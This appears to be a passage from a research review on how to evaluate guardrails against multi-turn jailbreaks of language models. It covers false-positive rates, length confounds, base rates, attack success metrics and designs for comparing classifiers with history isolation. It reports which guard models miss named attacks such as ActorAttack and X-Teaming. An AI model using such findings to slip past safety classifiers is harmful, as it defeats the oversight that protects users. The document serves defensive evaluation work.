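Many tests pair multi-turn attacks with harmless single messages. Wang, Ji and colleagues measured false positives on 805 everyday instructions and 1,000 harmless prompts that sound harmful. WildGuard flagged more than 10% of the harmful-sounding prompts when it read only the request, and less than 5% when it also read the answer. These prompts had no earlier turns, so the lower rate must come from reading the answer, although Wang, Ji and colleagues credit it to fuller use of the interaction history.

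How often a defence flags single prompts can be a very poor guide to how often it flags conversations. GradSafe flagged only 3 of 1,805 harmless prompts (0.17%) in the tests for *HE-Guardrail* (2026), but over 90% of the real conversations in one test by Sheta and colleagues. The two tests used different thresholds, so their results do not contradict each other. *HE-Guardrail* also attributes GradSafe's low rate to a permissive rule. Llama Guard flagged 33 of the same harmless prompts but stopped more attacks than GradSafe.

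Harmless conversations have to match the attacks in length, or a classifier can do well just by counting messages. In one version of the CoSafe data, every gradual attack has three user messages and every harmless conversation has one. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* points out that length alone separates the two groups perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0.

Removing the turn count from a classifier's input does not stop it from relying on conversation length. In *PSYCHOPASS*, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) trained classifiers to distinguish successful from failed attacks in 7,525 automated conversations, using measurements of how the text's meaning shifts from message to message. The AUROC was 0.991 with or without the turn count. Failed attacks ran to the eight-turn limit, while successful ones ended after 3.3 turns on average, and several of the other measurements also grow with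 length. When the researchers compared conversations over the same six turns, the AUROC dropped to between 0.65 and 0.70. The test included no harmless users, so the remaining signal may not help to distinguish attackers from harmless users such as students.

*Stateful Guardrails* uses a better design, with 1,200 eight-turn sessions in which attacks are paired with harmless sessions on the same topics. Its developers trained their detector on one part of the data, chose the threshold on another and reported results on a third. However, the sessions are synthetic, and three existing classifiers reached an AUROC of about 1.0 on a paraphrased version of them, so the test is too easy to rank them. On a set with human-written attacks, one of the three, Llama Guard 3, scored only 0.695, while Qwen3Guard scored 0.997. The attacks and harmless conversations in that set have the same length but come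 from different collections, so differences in style could still help a classifier.

Yan and colleagues also matched harmless conversations to attacks by topic and approximate length when they tested SafeDream. GPT-4o wrote a harmless counterpart for each attack, and three classifiers checked every turn. If any of them flagged a turn as harmful, the researchers generated the conversation again. This keeps harmful text out of the control set, but it also removes harmless conversations that classifiers tend to mistake for harmful ones, so the false-positive rate may look lower than it would in use.

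A demanding set would keep those conversations once people had confirmed they were harmless. It could include nurses who ask about overdoses, security staff who ask how an intrusion works, and users who reword an honest request after a refusal. Researchers should report the rate for this set separately from the rate for ordinary conversations, since in a combined rate, many chats about cooking could hide a serious problem for nurses.

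The threshold also has to suit the model and the users. When Sheta and colleagues tested GradSafe on Qwen2.5-7B with a threshold chosen on Llama, it flagged 39% to 83% of the harmless conversations, depending on how many messages it processed at once.

### False alarms over many turns and many users

Take an invented classifier that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless turns. If its errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless conversation of 20 turns would be

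1 − 0.999^20 ≈ 2%

Turns are not independent, because they come from the same person, often on the same subject, and a classifier that reads the history receives much of the same text each time. If it makes an error at turn 6, it will probably make the same error at turn 7. If all the false alarms occur in one conversation in 500, where the classifier flags 10 of the 20 turns, the rate per turn is still 0.1%, but only 0.2% of conversations contain a false alarm. The users affected would find the system almost unusable.

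If the false-alarm rate averages 0.1% at every turn, the chance of a false alarm in a 20-turn conversation cannot exceed 20 × 0.1% = 2%, so assuming independence gives nearly the worst case. But if the 0.1% comes from a test on single messages, the rate at turn 15 of a long conversation could be much higher. It is safest to count false alarms in whole conversations.

A second invented example shows what happens when attacks are rare. Suppose that 100 of a service's 1,000,000 conversations are malicious, and that a classifier detects 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones:

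0.90 × 100 = 90 true alarms

0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999 false alarms

Fewer than 1% of the alarms are correct. For half of them to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.009%, or about one harmless conversation in 11,000.

In the test set used by Hu, Salih and colleagues, 41.7% of the conversations are jailbreaks. With that mix, 98.5% of the same classifier's alarms would be correct. Researchers include so many attacks because they need them to measure the detection rate.

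Measuring a very low false-positive rate takes many harmless conversations. If a classifier flags none of n harmless conversations, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 harmless conversations with no false alarms.

### Timing, attacker effort and cost

Researchers who report how many turns before or after the closure point the first alarm came should also report the share of attacks the classifier missed. Otherwise, an average warning of two turns could come from a classifier that caught nearly every attack or from one that caught only a few easy ones.

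Researchers feed a stored test conversation to the classifier one turn at a time to find the turn that raises the first alarm. A longer conversation has more chances to produce one high score, so the threshold should take length into account, as Sheta and colleagues recommend.

A single attack success rate is also a poor measure of how hard the attacker had to work. TurnGate's results are more informative because they cover both five and 25 attempts per goal. Researchers can also report the median number of messages before the first success. Making attackers send ten times as many messages is valuable if the service limits attempts or investigates repeated alarms, but otherwise an automated attacker can run for longer.

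Wang, Ji and colleagues define the time cost as

extra delay = T(model with guardrail) − T(model alone)

T is the average response time. They calculate the additional graphics memory the same way. On harmless requests, most guardrails added no more than about half a second. The version of GuardReasoner that reasons about each request before the main model answers had the lowest average attack success rate over nine attacks, 13.5%, but it was among the slowest and used the most memory. Guard models took longer when they checked answers than when they checked requests, because they had to wait for the main model to finish.

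During an attack, the extra delay can be negative, because blocking a request saves the time needed to write an answer. The delay on harmless requests is therefore the main figure for operators to look at. The user's waiting time also differs from the total computing time. In THRD, Ma and colleagues evaluate an answer only after sending it, so the user doesn't wait for the evaluation, but it still requires computation.

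Combining such measures into one score can mislead an operator concerned about gradual jailbreaks. Wang, Ji and colleagues averaged five of them: ASR, delay, memory, false positives and the share of attacks the guardrail let through. Prompt Guard came first, partly because it is fast and small, although it let through 99.5% of the stored ActorAttack attempts and all of the X-Teaming attacks.

### Why scores from different papers cannot be ranked

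DeepContext's F1 of 0.84, TRACE's average ASR of 14.5% and TurnGate's combined score of 0.699 do not form a ranking. F1 describes only the classifier, while ASR also depends on the main model:

ASR = P(model complies) × P(defence misses the attack | model complies)

In results from Wang, Ji and colleagues, a filter that looks for unnatural text let through every stored ActorAttack attempt, so its recall was zero. The ASR was still only 22.7% because the main model resisted most of the attacks. A system that refused every request would have an ASR of zero, and its F1 would be 0.67 if half the test conversations were harmful.

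Even a classifier's recall isn't enough to calculate the attack success rate (ASR). Suppose a model alone complies with 20% of attacks, and a classifier misses 10% of the same attacks. The ASR could be anywhere from zero, if the model refuses every attack the classifier misses, to 10%, if it complies with all of them.

Some papers use other measures. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports an overall detection success rate, which combines checks on the request and the answer. It also reports a false-positive rate of 0.1% for Llama Guard 4, while *HE-Guardrail* reports 1.83% for Llama Guard. The two rates come from different harmless prompts, and possibly different versions of the guard model, so the lower rate is not evidence that Llama Guard improved.

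To rank defences, researchers would have to test them with the same main model and the same harmless conversations, and set each defence's threshold to give the same false-positive rate. They could then compare attack success rates, using the same attacker, attack budget and judge for every defence.

### Separating classification from isolation

To determine whether an operator should classify turns, isolate the history or do both, researchers would have to test four conditions (no defence, each defence alone and both together) with the same attack goals, attacker, budget and harmless users. Comparing only the complete defence with no defence does not separate the effects of its two parts. The attack success rates (ASRs) in this table are invented.

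| | Full history | Reduced history |
|---|---|---|
| No classifier | 60% | 40% |
| Classifier | 20% | 25% |

In this example, each defence helps when used alone, but the combination does worse than the classifier with the full history. The classifier lowers the ASR by 40 points with the full history and by only 15 with the reduced one. The difference is the interaction between the defences:

(60 − 20) − (40 − 25) = 25 points

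The interaction can be positive even when the defences do not conflict. If the combination had an ASR of 15%, using both defences would be better than using either one, but the interaction would still be 15 points because both would stop some of the same attacks.

The combined condition needs two versions. In one, the classifier and the main model receive the same reduced history. In the other, the classifier receives the full history and only the main model's history is reduced. If the ASR is much lower in the second version, the omitted turns contained evidence that the classifier needed.

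Researchers would also have to choose a new threshold for each condition that uses a classifier, so that all these conditions flag the same share of harmless conversations. Otherwise a lower ASR might only mean that the classifier had become stricter. They would need to check how well the system answers harmless follow-up questions, because isolation can make answers worse without causing refusals. The attackers should be live, for the reasons given above.

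No published study appears to have made this comparison. Kumarappan and Mujoo compared attacks with and without the conversation history but did not add a classifier. Wei and colleagues measured how much of the history an attack needs, but their defence experiments left the conversations unchanged.

*ShallowDefend* (2026) tests a classification defence in which the model writes an assessment of the user's intent, then a decision, then an answer. The developers removed the assessment and the decision one at a time, measured safety and over-refusal, and concluded that the decision accounts for most of the defence's effect. None of these tests changes the conversation history.

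*Reactivating Alignment* (2026) combines the two ideas more directly. Its method extracts the user's intention, removes words that may be manipulative, and scores several shortened versions of the text for harm. This resembles pretext stripping because it changes what the judge reads. However, these steps happen after the main model has written its answer, so the method cannot test how the main model would have responded to a shorter history.
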